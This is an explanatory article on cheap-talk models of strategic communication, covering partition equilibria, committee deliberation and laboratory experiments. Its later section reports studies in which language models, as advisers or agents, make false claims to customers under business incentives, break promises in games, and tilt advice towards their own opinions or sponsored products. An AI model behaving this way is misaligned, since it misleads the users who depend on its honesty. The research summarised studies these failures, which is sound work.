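# Cheap-talk models of deliberation among people with different preferences

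## What the models assume about values, beliefs and talk

Cheap-talk models of deliberation are mathematical models of what people tell each other before a decision when talking doesn't itself make anyone better or worse off, nobody can check the claims, and the speakers want different things. They are part of game theory, the study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Economists and political scientists use them to think about lobbyists and legislators, experts and ministers, and juries or committees that talk and then vote. In 1960, Thomas Schelling noticed that talk affects people with common interests differently from people with opposed ones. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, an MIT lecture on cheap talk, the cases in between led Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to work on the 1982 paper from which most of this literature descends.

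People may disagree about a policy because they expect different results from it, or because they expect the same results but want different ones. In the models, talk can change what people believe, but what they ultimately want stays fixed. The models can therefore help estimate how much of a disagreement shared information would remove, but they can't test whether a good argument can change someone's values, as some critics insist it can.

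### Outcome preferences and policy preferences

The philosopher Christian List gives a simple case in a survey of the field. A person who prefers nuclear power to coal, or coal to nuclear, may switch on learning what each does to the environment. Her preference for a clean environment over a polluted one has not moved. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, calls the preference that switched "surface-level" and the one that stayed put "fundamental". Here the fundamental kind will go by the name *outcome preference*: what a person wants to happen in the world. A *policy preference* is the action she favours given what she currently believes about its results. (Economists usually write "primitive" and "induced" preferences.)

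A small model by two political economists at Northwestern University, David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen, puts numbers on the distinction. In Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2002), *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, a committee of three must choose between two alternatives, x and y. One of them is the fair choice, and nobody knows for certain which. That unknown fact is the *state*. Each member also has a private interest in one of the alternatives. A member's utility from alternative z is

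U = λu(z) + (1 − λ)f(z | state)

Here u(z) is 1 if z serves the member's private interest and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if z is fair in the true state and 0 otherwise, and λ is the weight on private interest.

If x is the fair choice with probability π, a member whose private interest lies with x expects a payoff of λ + (1 − λ)π from x and (1 − λ)(1 − π) from y. She therefore favours x when π is at least (1 − 2λ)/(2(1 − λ)). For a member whose private interest lies with y, the threshold is 1/(2(1 − λ)). When λ is 0.2, the thresholds are 0.375 and 0.625.

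| Probability that x is fair | Member biased to x: utility of x, of y | Member biased to y: utility of x, of y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.24, 0.76 | both favour y |
| 0.5 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | they disagree |
| 0.7 | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.56, 0.44 | both favour x |

At even odds the two members hold the same belief and still disagree, so the cause must be their private interests. If evidence raises the probability to 0.7, they agree, even though their interests have not changed. Information can therefore resolve a disagreement caused by different values. Members with the same values can also disagree. If two members are both biased to x, but one believes the probability is 0.3 and the other 0.5, they will favour different alternatives until they share their information.

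The amount of evidence needed to end the disagreement depends on its quality. Each member of the committee may hold a *signal*, a private and imperfect piece of evidence about the state. If signals are right 70 per cent of the time, then starting from even odds, one signal in favour of x raises the probability to 0.7, and both members prefer x. If signals are right only 60 per cent of the time, one signal raises the probability only to 0.6, which is inside the band of disagreement. A surplus of two signals raises it to about 0.69, which is outside the band. The band widens with selfishness. At λ = 0.4 it runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.83, and once λ passes one half, no evidence about fairness can change which option anyone prefers.

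The gap between the two thresholds is an instance of *bias*, the difference between what two people would choose if they both had all the available facts. Among jurors, it is a difference in how much evidence each needs to convict. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen 2005) describes a jury of three in which each juror privately sees one piece of evidence. Two of the jurors will convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while the third needs only one. All three want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. But if two pieces point to guilt and one to innocence, they can share all their evidence and still disagree. Austen-Smith and Feddersen say a committee has an "underlying consensus" when full sharing would always lead its members to the same choice.

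In List's account, bias can reflect beliefs as well as values. Jurors may differ in how sure of guilt they need to be to convict, which is a matter of values, but they may also start with different prior probabilities of guilt. Either difference can leave them in disagreement after they have pooled every signal. A juror who convicts readily may care less about jailing an innocent person, or may think that the police seldom charge one, and both can lead to the same verdicts. The disagreement that survives talk in these models is therefore an upper limit on the conflict of values, since some of it may come from different prior beliefs.

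### Three things a group might agree on

Political theorists who write about deliberative democracy often hope that discussion will end in consensus, without saying what the consensus is about. In their October 2002 draft, Austen-Smith and Feddersen distinguish three things it could be about.

*Preference consensus*, the most ambitious kind, is reached when discussion changes people's outcome preferences until everybody wants the same decision. *Informational consensus* is less ambitious. People come to agree on what each action would probably lead to, but may still disagree about which action to take. *Justificatory consensus* is agreement that no publicly acceptable argument remains for any other action. Jurors, for example, must by law rely only on permissible evidence, so they can disagree about whether the defendant committed the crime and still all accept that he is legally innocent.

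The models pursue informational consensus, partly because game theorists know how to model it. Austen-Smith and Feddersen grant that outcome preferences probably do change over time, but they object that nobody has clearly explained how discussion changes them, or how an observer could tell such a change from a change in beliefs about consequences. If a committee member comes to support x after a long meeting, either change could be the reason. They also think that much of what theorists call "transforming" preferences can be understood as a change in policy preferences, which information can produce. Game theorists had hardly studied justification, which requires working out which reasons count as legitimate, a large subject in political philosophy.

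This is a defensible choice of subject, but the λ model shows its limits. Every member of that committee has the same idea of fairness and gives it the same weight. Austen-Smith and Feddersen acknowledge that real people differ on this, and that an argument that moves a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, may be irrelevant to a follower of John Rawls, who looks first to the worst off. They set such differences aside for convenience. The only conflict of values left in the model is between private interests, so it can't represent a dispute between two public-spirited people with different moral principles.

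*Why They Disagree* (2025) tries to measure how much of a real dispute comes from beliefs and how much from values, by analysing the text of three debates about AI risk among experts and people close to the field. The speakers' arguments differed more often over what will happen and how the world works than over which outcomes are desirable, and values were never the largest single source of conflict. Because speakers may leave their values unspoken, the analysis also reconstructs implicit premises. A further worry, from game theory, is that somebody who wants x for private reasons will persuade few people by saying so, and has every reason to argue instead that x is fair. Austen-Smith and Feddersen point out that a rule against appeals to self-interest does not keep self-interest out of arguments about the common good. One would therefore expect a transcript full of factual disagreement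 even from people who differ over values, if they know how to argue, as well as from people who differ over facts.

### Cheap talk and equilibrium

*Cheap talk* is a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. In the November 2002 revision of their paper, Austen-Smith and Feddersen define it as a statement that does not itself change what the speaker gets from any outcome, though it may change which outcome occurs. It can do this only by changing what a listener believes. The informed party who speaks is the *adviser*, and the party who listens and acts is the *decision-maker*. Most papers call them "sender" and "receiver".

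*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, and a firm, Rayco, to show why a listener might believe a message that the speaker could easily fake. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks the two equally likely and has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. Suppose the right job gives Sally a payoff of 2 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low, while the wrong job gives her nothing. Rayco gets 1 from putting her in the right job if her ability is high, 3 if it is low, and nothing from a mismatch. Sally will tell the truth, because a lie would put her in a job she does badly and dislikes.

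If the demanding job paid better, so that Sally got 2 from it whatever her ability, a low-ability Sally would make the same claim as a high-ability one. Rayco would learn nothing from the claim and would ignore her.

The tool behind both conclusions is *equilibrium*, here of the type that economists call perfect Bayesian. It imposes three conditions:

- In every state the adviser sends a message that serves her best, given how the decision-maker will respond.
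- After every message the decision-maker takes the action that is best given his beliefs.
- Those beliefs follow from the adviser's strategy by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

If only high-ability applicants ever say "high", hearing it raises Rayco's probability that the applicant has high ability from one half to one. If applicants say it equally often whatever their ability, the probability stays at one half.

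In an equilibrium with *full revelation*, the decision-maker can work out the adviser's information exactly from her message. In a committee, this must hold for every speaker's signal. With a single adviser and a decision-maker who has one best action in each state, full revelation is possible if, whatever the true state, the adviser never prefers an action that the decision-maker would take in another state. Sally meets this condition in the first version of the story but not in the second. An adviser whose interests only partly match the decision-maker's can often still convey some information, but bias makes her advice less precise.

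In a *babbling equilibrium*, messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. Every cheap-talk game has one. If Rayco ignores Sally, she loses nothing by sending messages unrelated to her ability, and if her messages are unrelated to her ability, Rayco is right to ignore them. Rayco then gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. This can happen even in the first version of the story, where both would gain from honest talk. So a proof that an informative equilibrium exists shows that honest talk could sustain itself, but it doesn't show that people will talk honestly.

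Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd between people who share a language and an interest. Real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But the most informative equilibrium is not always the one to expect. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She gets 3 if Rayco hires her as a manager while her knowledge is still private, but only 2 if she reveals the right task beforehand, because Rayco then hires her for that task alone. Full revelation is an equilibrium here too, but only if Rayco interprets everything she might say, including a refusal to answer, as naming one of the tasks. Sally would do better to keep quiet, and it is hard to see why Rayco would interpret her silence that way.

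Speakers in all these games lie whenever it benefits them. The political scientist Jürg Steiner argues in *Concept Stretching* (2008) that this makes the games strategic bargaining rather than deliberation, since deliberators are by definition truthful and open to the better argument. *In Response to Jurg Steiner's "Concept Stretching"* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen 2008) replies that telling people to be truthful matters only if they might otherwise not be, and that the models are meant to find conditions under which a self-interested speaker would be truthful anyway. The reply seems right about truthfulness, because a theory that assumed honesty could not identify the committees in which members might lie.

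### Hard evidence and commitment

In cheap-talk models, the adviser can say anything in any state, and the decision-maker then does whatever looks best. Three related families of models remove some of this freedom.

*Hard evidence* is information that an adviser can withhold but not fake, such as an authentic laboratory report. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats hard evidence and cheap talk as the two ends of a scale. Lying is impossible with hard evidence, and in cheap talk it has no drawback in itself. Most real communication falls in between, because lying takes effort, risks a penalty or troubles the conscience.

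In models of *Bayesian persuasion* the adviser has the power of *commitment*, which means that she binds herself to a rule for what to disclose before she learns the state. An example from Wolitzky shows how this helps her. The state is 1 or 2, with equal probability. The decision-maker can do nothing (action 0) or try to match the state with action 1 or 2, and will try only if at least 75 per cent sure of the state. The adviser wants the action with the highest number, whatever the state. Suppose she commits to report "2" always when the state is 2 and one time in three when it is 1. A report of "2" is then right exactly 75 per cent of the time, so the decision-maker acts on it, and the action averages 5/3. Without commitment she would report "2" every time, the decision-maker would learn nothing from the report, and the highest average she can get in any equilibrium is 1.

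The distinction between commitment and hard evidence is less sharp than this suggests. Kamenica (2019) reports that an adviser who publicly chooses how much to find out, and then discloses verifiable findings as she pleases, produces the same outcomes as one with full commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Stewart, 2025) shows that under general conditions she can do equally well for herself even if she gathers her evidence in private.

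In models of *delegation*, the decision-maker commits to a rule that turns messages into actions. The extreme case is to hand over the decision altogether. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a decision-maker does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. An agent who expects the decision-maker to second-guess her advice has a reason to distort it, and handing her the decision removes that reason.

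### Hearings and deliberating committees

In a *hearing*, people advise someone who knows less than they do and who decides alone, as when a minister takes evidence from industry groups. In a deliberating committee, the people who speak also vote. When Austen-Smith and Feddersen surveyed the field in 2002, almost all the formal papers with "debate" or "deliberation" in the title were about hearings.

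A witness at a hearing can only speak, whereas a committee member speaks, listens to the others and then votes. At both stages, she has to consider when her choice would matter. A message or vote is *pivotal* when changing it would change the outcome. A rational member chooses as if hers were pivotal, since otherwise her choice makes no difference. Being pivotal can itself be informative, because it depends on what the others have seen and said.

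A committee also has no single set of preferences for advice to appeal to. Austen-Smith and Feddersen give the example of seven voters whose minds no information could change, four for x and three for y. Under majority rule x wins, but if x needs five votes, y wins, and no speech could change either result.

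## One biased adviser: the Crawford–Sobel model and its tests

The simplest case has one adviser and one decision-maker. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model an adviser who knows the facts, whose preferences differ slightly from the decision-maker's, and who can say whatever she likes. In every equilibrium, the possible states of the world are divided into intervals, and she reveals only which interval contains the true state. Economists call this a *partition equilibrium*. The closer the two parties' preferences are, the more she can convey.

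Most applications use a version simple enough to work through by hand. The state, ω, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser sees it and sends a message. The decision-maker sees only the message and chooses an action, a. The decision-maker's payoff is −(a − ω)², so he wants the action to match the state. The adviser's payoff is −(a − ω − b)², so she wants the action to exceed the state by b, her bias. The adviser might be an engineer who knows what a flood barrier ought to cost, and the decision-maker a minister who would spend slightly less than she would even if he knew everything she knows. Both know b, and nothing either of them learns will change it.

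### Why full revelation fails

Suppose the minister believed the engineer's figures. With b at 0.08 and a state of 0.40, the engineer would say 0.48 and get exactly the action she wanted. If he learned to subtract 0.08, she would say 0.56. A more elaborate code would not help them, because whenever he can work out the exact state from her message, she does better to send the message for a higher state.

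This depends on her being able to exaggerate slightly. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and b is 3/16. An adviser who sees 0 and reports it gets an action 3/16 below the one she wants. If she claims 1/4 instead, the action is only 1/16 too high for her, so she lies. If b were below 1/8, even the smallest exaggeration would leave the action further from her ideal than the truth would, so she would be honest. A finer grid of states makes lying worthwhile again.

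When the state can take any value between 0 and 1, the adviser can bring about only a finite number of different actions. For any two actions that occur in equilibrium, there is a state in which she is indifferent between them. Her ideal action in that state is halfway between the two, and since her ideal action is always b above the state, the state is b below the halfway point. She brings about the lower action only in states below this one. The decision-maker matches his action to the average of those states, so the lower action is also at least b below the halfway point. The two actions are therefore at least 2b apart, and only finitely many such actions fit between 0 and 1. She brings about each action over an unbroken range of states, so her messages reveal only which interval the state is in.

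### How long the intervals are

A decision-maker who knows only that the state lies in a certain interval chooses its midpoint. The intervals have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, from the bottom up. An adviser who sees a state exactly on the boundary between intervals j and j + 1 must be indifferent between the messages for those two intervals. If she preferred one of them, an adviser whose state was just inside the other interval would prefer it too, and would send it instead of the message for her own interval.

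The midpoint of the lower interval is ℓⱼ/2 below the boundary, the midpoint of the upper one is ℓⱼ₊₁/2 above it, and her ideal action is b above it. The two midpoints are equally far from her ideal if

ℓⱼ/2 + b = ℓⱼ₊₁/2 − b, which gives ℓⱼ₊₁ = ℓⱼ + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so advice is most precise at the low end, where the adviser admits something she would rather not be true. Her advice becomes vaguer as her claims get closer to what she wants the decision-maker to believe.

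The lengths must add up to 1. With N intervals, that means

Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The first interval has a positive length only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Solving for the largest whole number that satisfies this gives

N = ⌈−1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Two intervals require b to be below 1/4. Once b reaches 1/4, the only equilibrium is babbling, although the two parties still have a good deal in common. Both want a higher action when the state is higher, and both would be better off if the adviser could somehow be believed.

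With b = 0.08, three intervals fit, because 2 × 0.08 × 3 × 2 = 0.96, which is less than 1. Splitting the remaining 0.04 three ways gives a first interval of about 0.013. The second and third are longer than the first by 0.32 and 0.64, so their lengths are about 0.333 and 0.653. The adviser in effect says whether the state is below about 0.013, between 0.013 and 0.347, or above 0.347, and the decision-maker responds with the midpoint of that interval, which is about 0.007, 0.180 or 0.673. Within an interval of length ℓ his expected squared error is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so his overall expected squared error is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the three intervals. This is about 0.026, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, under babbling.

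*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most informative equilibrium for each of the four biases it uses to test language models. The last row of the table below adds the point at which talk fails.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Lengths of the intervals | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 0.003 |
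| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

These figures help show how much of a disagreement comes from beliefs and how much from values. The expected squared gap between the action the adviser wants and the action the decision-maker takes is the decision-maker's expected squared error plus b², or 0.0263 + 0.0064 at b = 0.08. By this measure, about four fifths of their disagreement comes from what the decision-maker doesn't know and the rest from the difference in what they want. But he lacks that information only because their preferences differ, since the adviser could tell him everything if b were zero. A modest difference in values can therefore look like a disagreement mainly about facts to someone who surveys the two parties afterwards.

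The failure at b = 1/4 also depends on the adviser having only one thing to talk about. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one. The seller knows how much each good is worth to the buyer and earns the same from selling either. Because the seller always wants a sale, general praise of the goods would convey nothing, but the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. When the values of the goods and of not buying are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, saying which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both parties gain. Wolitzky doubts how robust this is, because a seller with even a slight private preference between the goods might choose what to say based on that preference.

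### Which equilibrium to expect

At b = 0.08 there are also a babbling equilibrium and one with two intervals, of 0.34 and 0.66. In general there is an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to the maximum. (Crawford and Sobel's own proof of this contained an error, which, Wolitzky notes, Kandori and Kono corrected in 2019.)

Before the adviser sees the state, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. The decision-maker wants better information, and the adviser agrees with him because she cannot raise his average action. In every equilibrium his actions average 1/2, the same as the state, so her bias always adds b² to her expected loss, and the rest of that loss comes from his errors. At b = 0.08 her expected loss is 0.090 under babbling and 0.033 with three intervals. It would be 0.006 if she could commit to telling the truth, but she would want to break that commitment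 as soon as she saw the state.

Seeing the state can also change which equilibrium she prefers. At a state of 0.42, babbling gives her an action of 0.5, which is her ideal, while the three-interval equilibrium gives her 0.673. Both parties prefer the most informative equilibrium before she sees the state, but for this reason Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, did not accept that preference as a good reason to expect it. The usual tests for discarding implausible equilibria don't help either. They restrict what a listener may infer from a message that nobody was supposed to send, but when messages don't directly affect payoffs, any equilibrium can have a version in which the adviser sometimes uses each message.

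Chen and colleagues proposed a condition called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium meets it if an adviser who sees the lowest possible state would not gain by proving it if she could. At b = 0.08, an adviser who sees 0 wants an action of 0.08. Proving the state would lead to an action of 0, which misses her ideal by 0.08. Babbling misses it by 0.42 and the two-interval equilibrium by 0.09, so in both she would rather prove the state. The three-interval equilibrium misses by only 0.073 and is the only one that meets the condition. With a uniform state and quadratic payoffs, an equilibrium fails the condition exactly when its first interval is longer than 4b, which is also exactly when an equilibrium with one more interval exists.

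The condition reflects the idea that an adviser known to want high actions should be able to admit that the state is low, since nobody would suspect her of inventing it. Chen and colleagues also give it a more formal basis. They suppose either that the adviser might always tell the truth and the decision-maker might always believe her, or that lying carries a small penalty. As these probabilities or the penalty shrink to zero, only equilibria that meet the condition can remain, provided that the adviser never sends a lower message in a higher state and the decision-maker never takes a lower action after a higher message. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) also assume that strategies are ordered in this way. They show that a single equilibrium survives when players repeatedly discard inferior strategies, and that players also reach it by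 repeatedly adjusting to one another's behaviour.

These assumptions are reasonable for people who share a language, in which "nine" ordinarily means more than "five", but they don't follow from the definition of cheap talk, which gives words no fixed meaning. Wolitzky considers it unclear how far either the ordering alone or a trace of honesty alone would select the informative equilibrium.

### Experiments with people

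The model is hard to test outside a laboratory because an observer seldom knows what an adviser knew or how biased she was, whereas an experimenter can set both. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, told some subjects a state and let them send messages to others, whose actions determined what both earned. The states and actions were the numbers from 1 to 4. Each session had four pairs of subjects, and each pair played three rounds. As the experimenters moved the two sides' preferences apart, messages became less informative. Actions also matched the state less often, although this was clear only between treatments that were not next to each other.

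The design left some doubt about which equilibrium people were playing. With four states, a decision-maker who ignores the message is indifferent between actions 2 and 3. If he breaks the tie by following the message, babbling looks the same as full revelation half the time. Cai and Wang pointed this out in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003), the working paper version of Cai and Wang (2006), and used a game that avoids the problem.

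Cai and Wang used five equally likely states, s = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the decision-maker could choose any whole number a from 1 to 9. He earned 110 − 10|a − s|^1.4 points, and the adviser earned 110 − 10|a − s − d|^1.4, where d is the bias. The subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, could see both sides' payoffs. The computer assigned roles anew each round and never paired the same two people twice, so nobody could build a reputation. The main sessions produced the following correlations.

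| Bias d | Most informative equilibrium | State and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | State and action: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | full revelation | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | {1, 3} or {5, 7, 9} | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | {1} or {3, 5, 7, 9} | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | babbling | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

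Every correlation falls as the bias grows, which fits the theory's central prediction well. But except at the smallest bias, advisers revealed more than they would in any equilibrium, and decision-makers trusted them more than they should have. Cai and Wang call this *overcommunication*.

The extra information did not improve decisions. At a bias of 4, decision-makers averaged 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they could have expected from ignoring the message and always choosing 5. Advisers gained from this, earning 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. The messages were still useful to anyone who could interpret them. In a 31-round session at this bias, a decision-maker who responded optimally to advisers' actual behavior would have averaged 76.6 points, while one who believed every message would have averaged 58.2.

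Much of the surplus information came from predictable exaggeration. At a bias of 4, subjects sent the message "9" in 332 of 580 rounds. Of the "5" messages, 44 per cent were sent when the state was 1 and only 29 per cent when it was 5. Many subjects had apparently just added their bias to the true state, and a listener who realised this could subtract it.

### Limited reasoning or a dislike of lying

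Cai and Wang tried to explain this pattern with *level-k reasoning*, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 adviser tells the truth, and a level-0 decision-maker believes her. A level-1 adviser expects to be believed and adds her bias, so at a bias of 4 she says "5" when the state is 1. A level-1 decision-maker expects this and subtracts the bias. A level-2 adviser expects the decision-maker to subtract and always says "9", so a level-2 decision-maker ignores her and chooses 5.

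Of the 32 people in the 31-round session, Cai and Wang classified only two as consistently truthful advisers. Eight added the bias, ten always said "9", four came closest to the best response to their listeners' actual behaviour, and eight fitted no type. Against the decision-makers in that session, a consistently truthful adviser could expect 22.8 points a round, compared with 50.3 for the best strategy. The mixture of types reproduces the observed correlations well, but only if the people who fitted no type are assumed to be truthful half the time and random otherwise. Cai and Wang chose that assumption as an illustration, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. They also fitted a model in which people have correct beliefs but make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them few points, and it explained the pattern fairly well too.

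Two simpler explanations fit the results less well. If people overcommunicate because they haven't yet understood the game, practice should reduce it, but Cai and Wang found no clear trend over the 31 rounds. They note that advisers did become more guarded and listeners less gullible in earlier experiments by Andreas Blume and colleagues, which had 60 rounds and gave players more information about how other pairs had played. If decision-makers defer to experts, they should do so less when the expert is sometimes wrong, but replacing the adviser's information with a random number 10 per cent of the time made no noticeable difference. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects in the five-state game and in a simpler one with three states.

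Another possibility is that people dislike lying. In Kartik's model the adviser suffers a penalty that rises ever more steeply as her claim gets further from the truth. She still exaggerates, because the decision-maker expects her to and would take the state to be lower than it is if she gave the true figure. In low states she sends a different inflated figure for each state, so he can work out the truth. Near the top of the scale she has too little room to keep doing this, so a range of high states share the highest messages. As the penalty grows, she comes close to telling the truth, and as it shrinks, her messages become more inflated and less informative. Kartik's example is stock analysts, who tend to overrate companies their own firm is underwriting but also have a reputation for accuracy to protect.

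Lying costs also weaken Dessein's case for delegation, which assumed there were none. Kartik found that when these costs are high enough, asking for advice can be better than handing over control, however large the conflict of interest.

Limited reasoning and a dislike of lying can both produce overcommunication. People who reveal too much because they haven't thought far enough ahead may stop when they gain experience or hire someone cleverer, but a dislike of lying should last. To separate the two explanations, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, ran an experiment that used team decisions and compared strategic with non-strategic communication. The great majority of truthful messages in the strategic setting were also the best responses to what the subjects believed about their listeners, so a dislike of lying is not needed to explain most of the truth-telling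 there.

### Language models as the adviser

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the adviser in the uniform-quadratic game and recorded 39,569 calls. The original plan included four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B). The researchers later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). Each prompt described the game, gave the state and the bias, and asked for one short message. Some prompts also told the model to maximise its own payoff, and others stressed honesty.

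The researchers measured how informative the messages were on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full revelation). The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its calls.

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As with people, the models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, but remained far more informative than the equilibrium allows. The models nearly always reported the state plus the bias, rather than dividing the states into intervals. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its payoff.

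Cai and Wang's level-1 advisers did the same. It is hard to call this truthful, since every figure is too high by the model's bias. Whether it does harm depends on the listener. A decision-maker who knows b can subtract it and recover the state, which leaves the adviser with a loss of b². One who believes the figure will choose exactly the action the adviser wants, except near the top of the scale. The benchmark had only the first kind of listener, a statistical procedure that learned from a model's own messages how they related to the state. The result therefore shows that the messages contained the information, but not that an ordinary user would extract it.

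The researchers then told the models the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 per cent. The four models without reasoning almost never did.

The researchers also tried a false hint, with two more intervals than the maximum, to see whether the successful models were calculating the answer or merely following the hint. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and gave the true partition in 9 to 35 per cent of messages, which suggests some calculation. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly used the impossible number, so its success with the correct hint might come from fitting a partition to whatever number it is given. The formula is also standard and very likely in the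 models' training data.

An error in the analysis nearly hid these results. The original procedure read the first number in each message as a value on the same scale as the state. That worked for a message such as "0.48", but with the hint, one message might be "Interval 7" and another might give an interval from 0.51 to 0.74, so the procedure compared a label with a boundary. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80 per cent of its messages, but the procedure scored it as using two intervals, with an informativeness of 0.17. When the researchers decoded each type of message separately, the informativeness rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value. They also compared the interval in the text directly with the correct ones, which requires no estimation, and the percentages above come from that check.

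The models didn't use the equilibrium without a hint, but this is weak evidence about whether they would be vague when vagueness helped them, because in this game it didn't. The statistical listener would correct for any regular exaggeration, so an adviser who revealed everything lost only b². At b = 0.08 that is 0.006, against 0.033 for the equilibrium partition. The hint made the adviser's result worse in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept this limitation and propose a game in which vagueness benefits the adviser as the next experiment. The models' bias was also just a number in a prompt. A single round with an invented payoff is a good test of whether a model can find the strategy, but a poor guide to what it does when its training or a company's instructions give it something to gain.

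Studies in more realistic settings are less reassuring. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models as customer-service agents for companies that would prefer not to pay what they owe. Before each conversation, the researchers asked a neutral question to check whether the model knew what the customer was entitled to, so that they would not mistake ignorance for lying. They then gave the model a private business objective that never mentioned deception. Some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several of the eight kinds of business tested. Further training aimed at honesty reduced the lying. Customers could look up the company's policy, so a lie carried some risk of exposure and the conversations were not pure cheap talk.

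The Crawford–Sobel model also assumes that the decision-maker knows the adviser's bias, and users of language models often don't. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt, to six models. When asked to argue for a given side, the models argued either side about equally well and showed almost no sign of their own opinions. When a user asked for advice on the same questions, all six leaned towards their own opinions, by very different amounts. A user who had seen only the even-handed arguments would have had no reason to discount the advice. These questions have no correct answer, so the lean is harder to describe as a distorted report of the state of the world. The advice may affect what people favour without containing anything false.

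Users may be better placed than the minister, who can't change what his engineer wants by asking her to be fair. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) examined twelve models that tended to recommend sponsored products, and found that a user's request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect in every one. The request did not work when the sponsored products were harmful. Other instructions may override a bias that comes from a company's instructions, but they would not change a fixed b in a payoff function.

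Other recent experiments concern promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models publicly announced what they would do in a game, then chose privately, and often broke their promises when it was in their interest. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that letting small models exchange messages before each round made their actions much steadier. The speakers in both experiments talk about their own next move, which they control, whereas an adviser reports a fact that she can't change.

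## Several advisers with different biases

A minister who doubts his engineer can ask a second adviser. If both advisers know the state, a lie by either of them will make their reports disagree. If the second adviser kept the engineer honest, the minister and the engineer would disagree only because they want different things, and no longer because the minister lacks information. Whether a second adviser has this effect depends on what the minister does when the reports conflict.

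### Punishing disagreement

Advisers are easiest to keep honest when both are biased in the same direction. Suppose the engineer wants to spend 0.08 more than the minister would, and a building contractor wants to spend 0.12 more. The minister asks them separately and believes the lower figure. If the state is 0.40 and the contractor says so, the engineer can't raise the action by claiming more, and claiming less would lower it. The contractor is in the same position, so both tell the truth. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, credits this observation to Vijay Krishna and John Morgan. The result holds for biases of any size.

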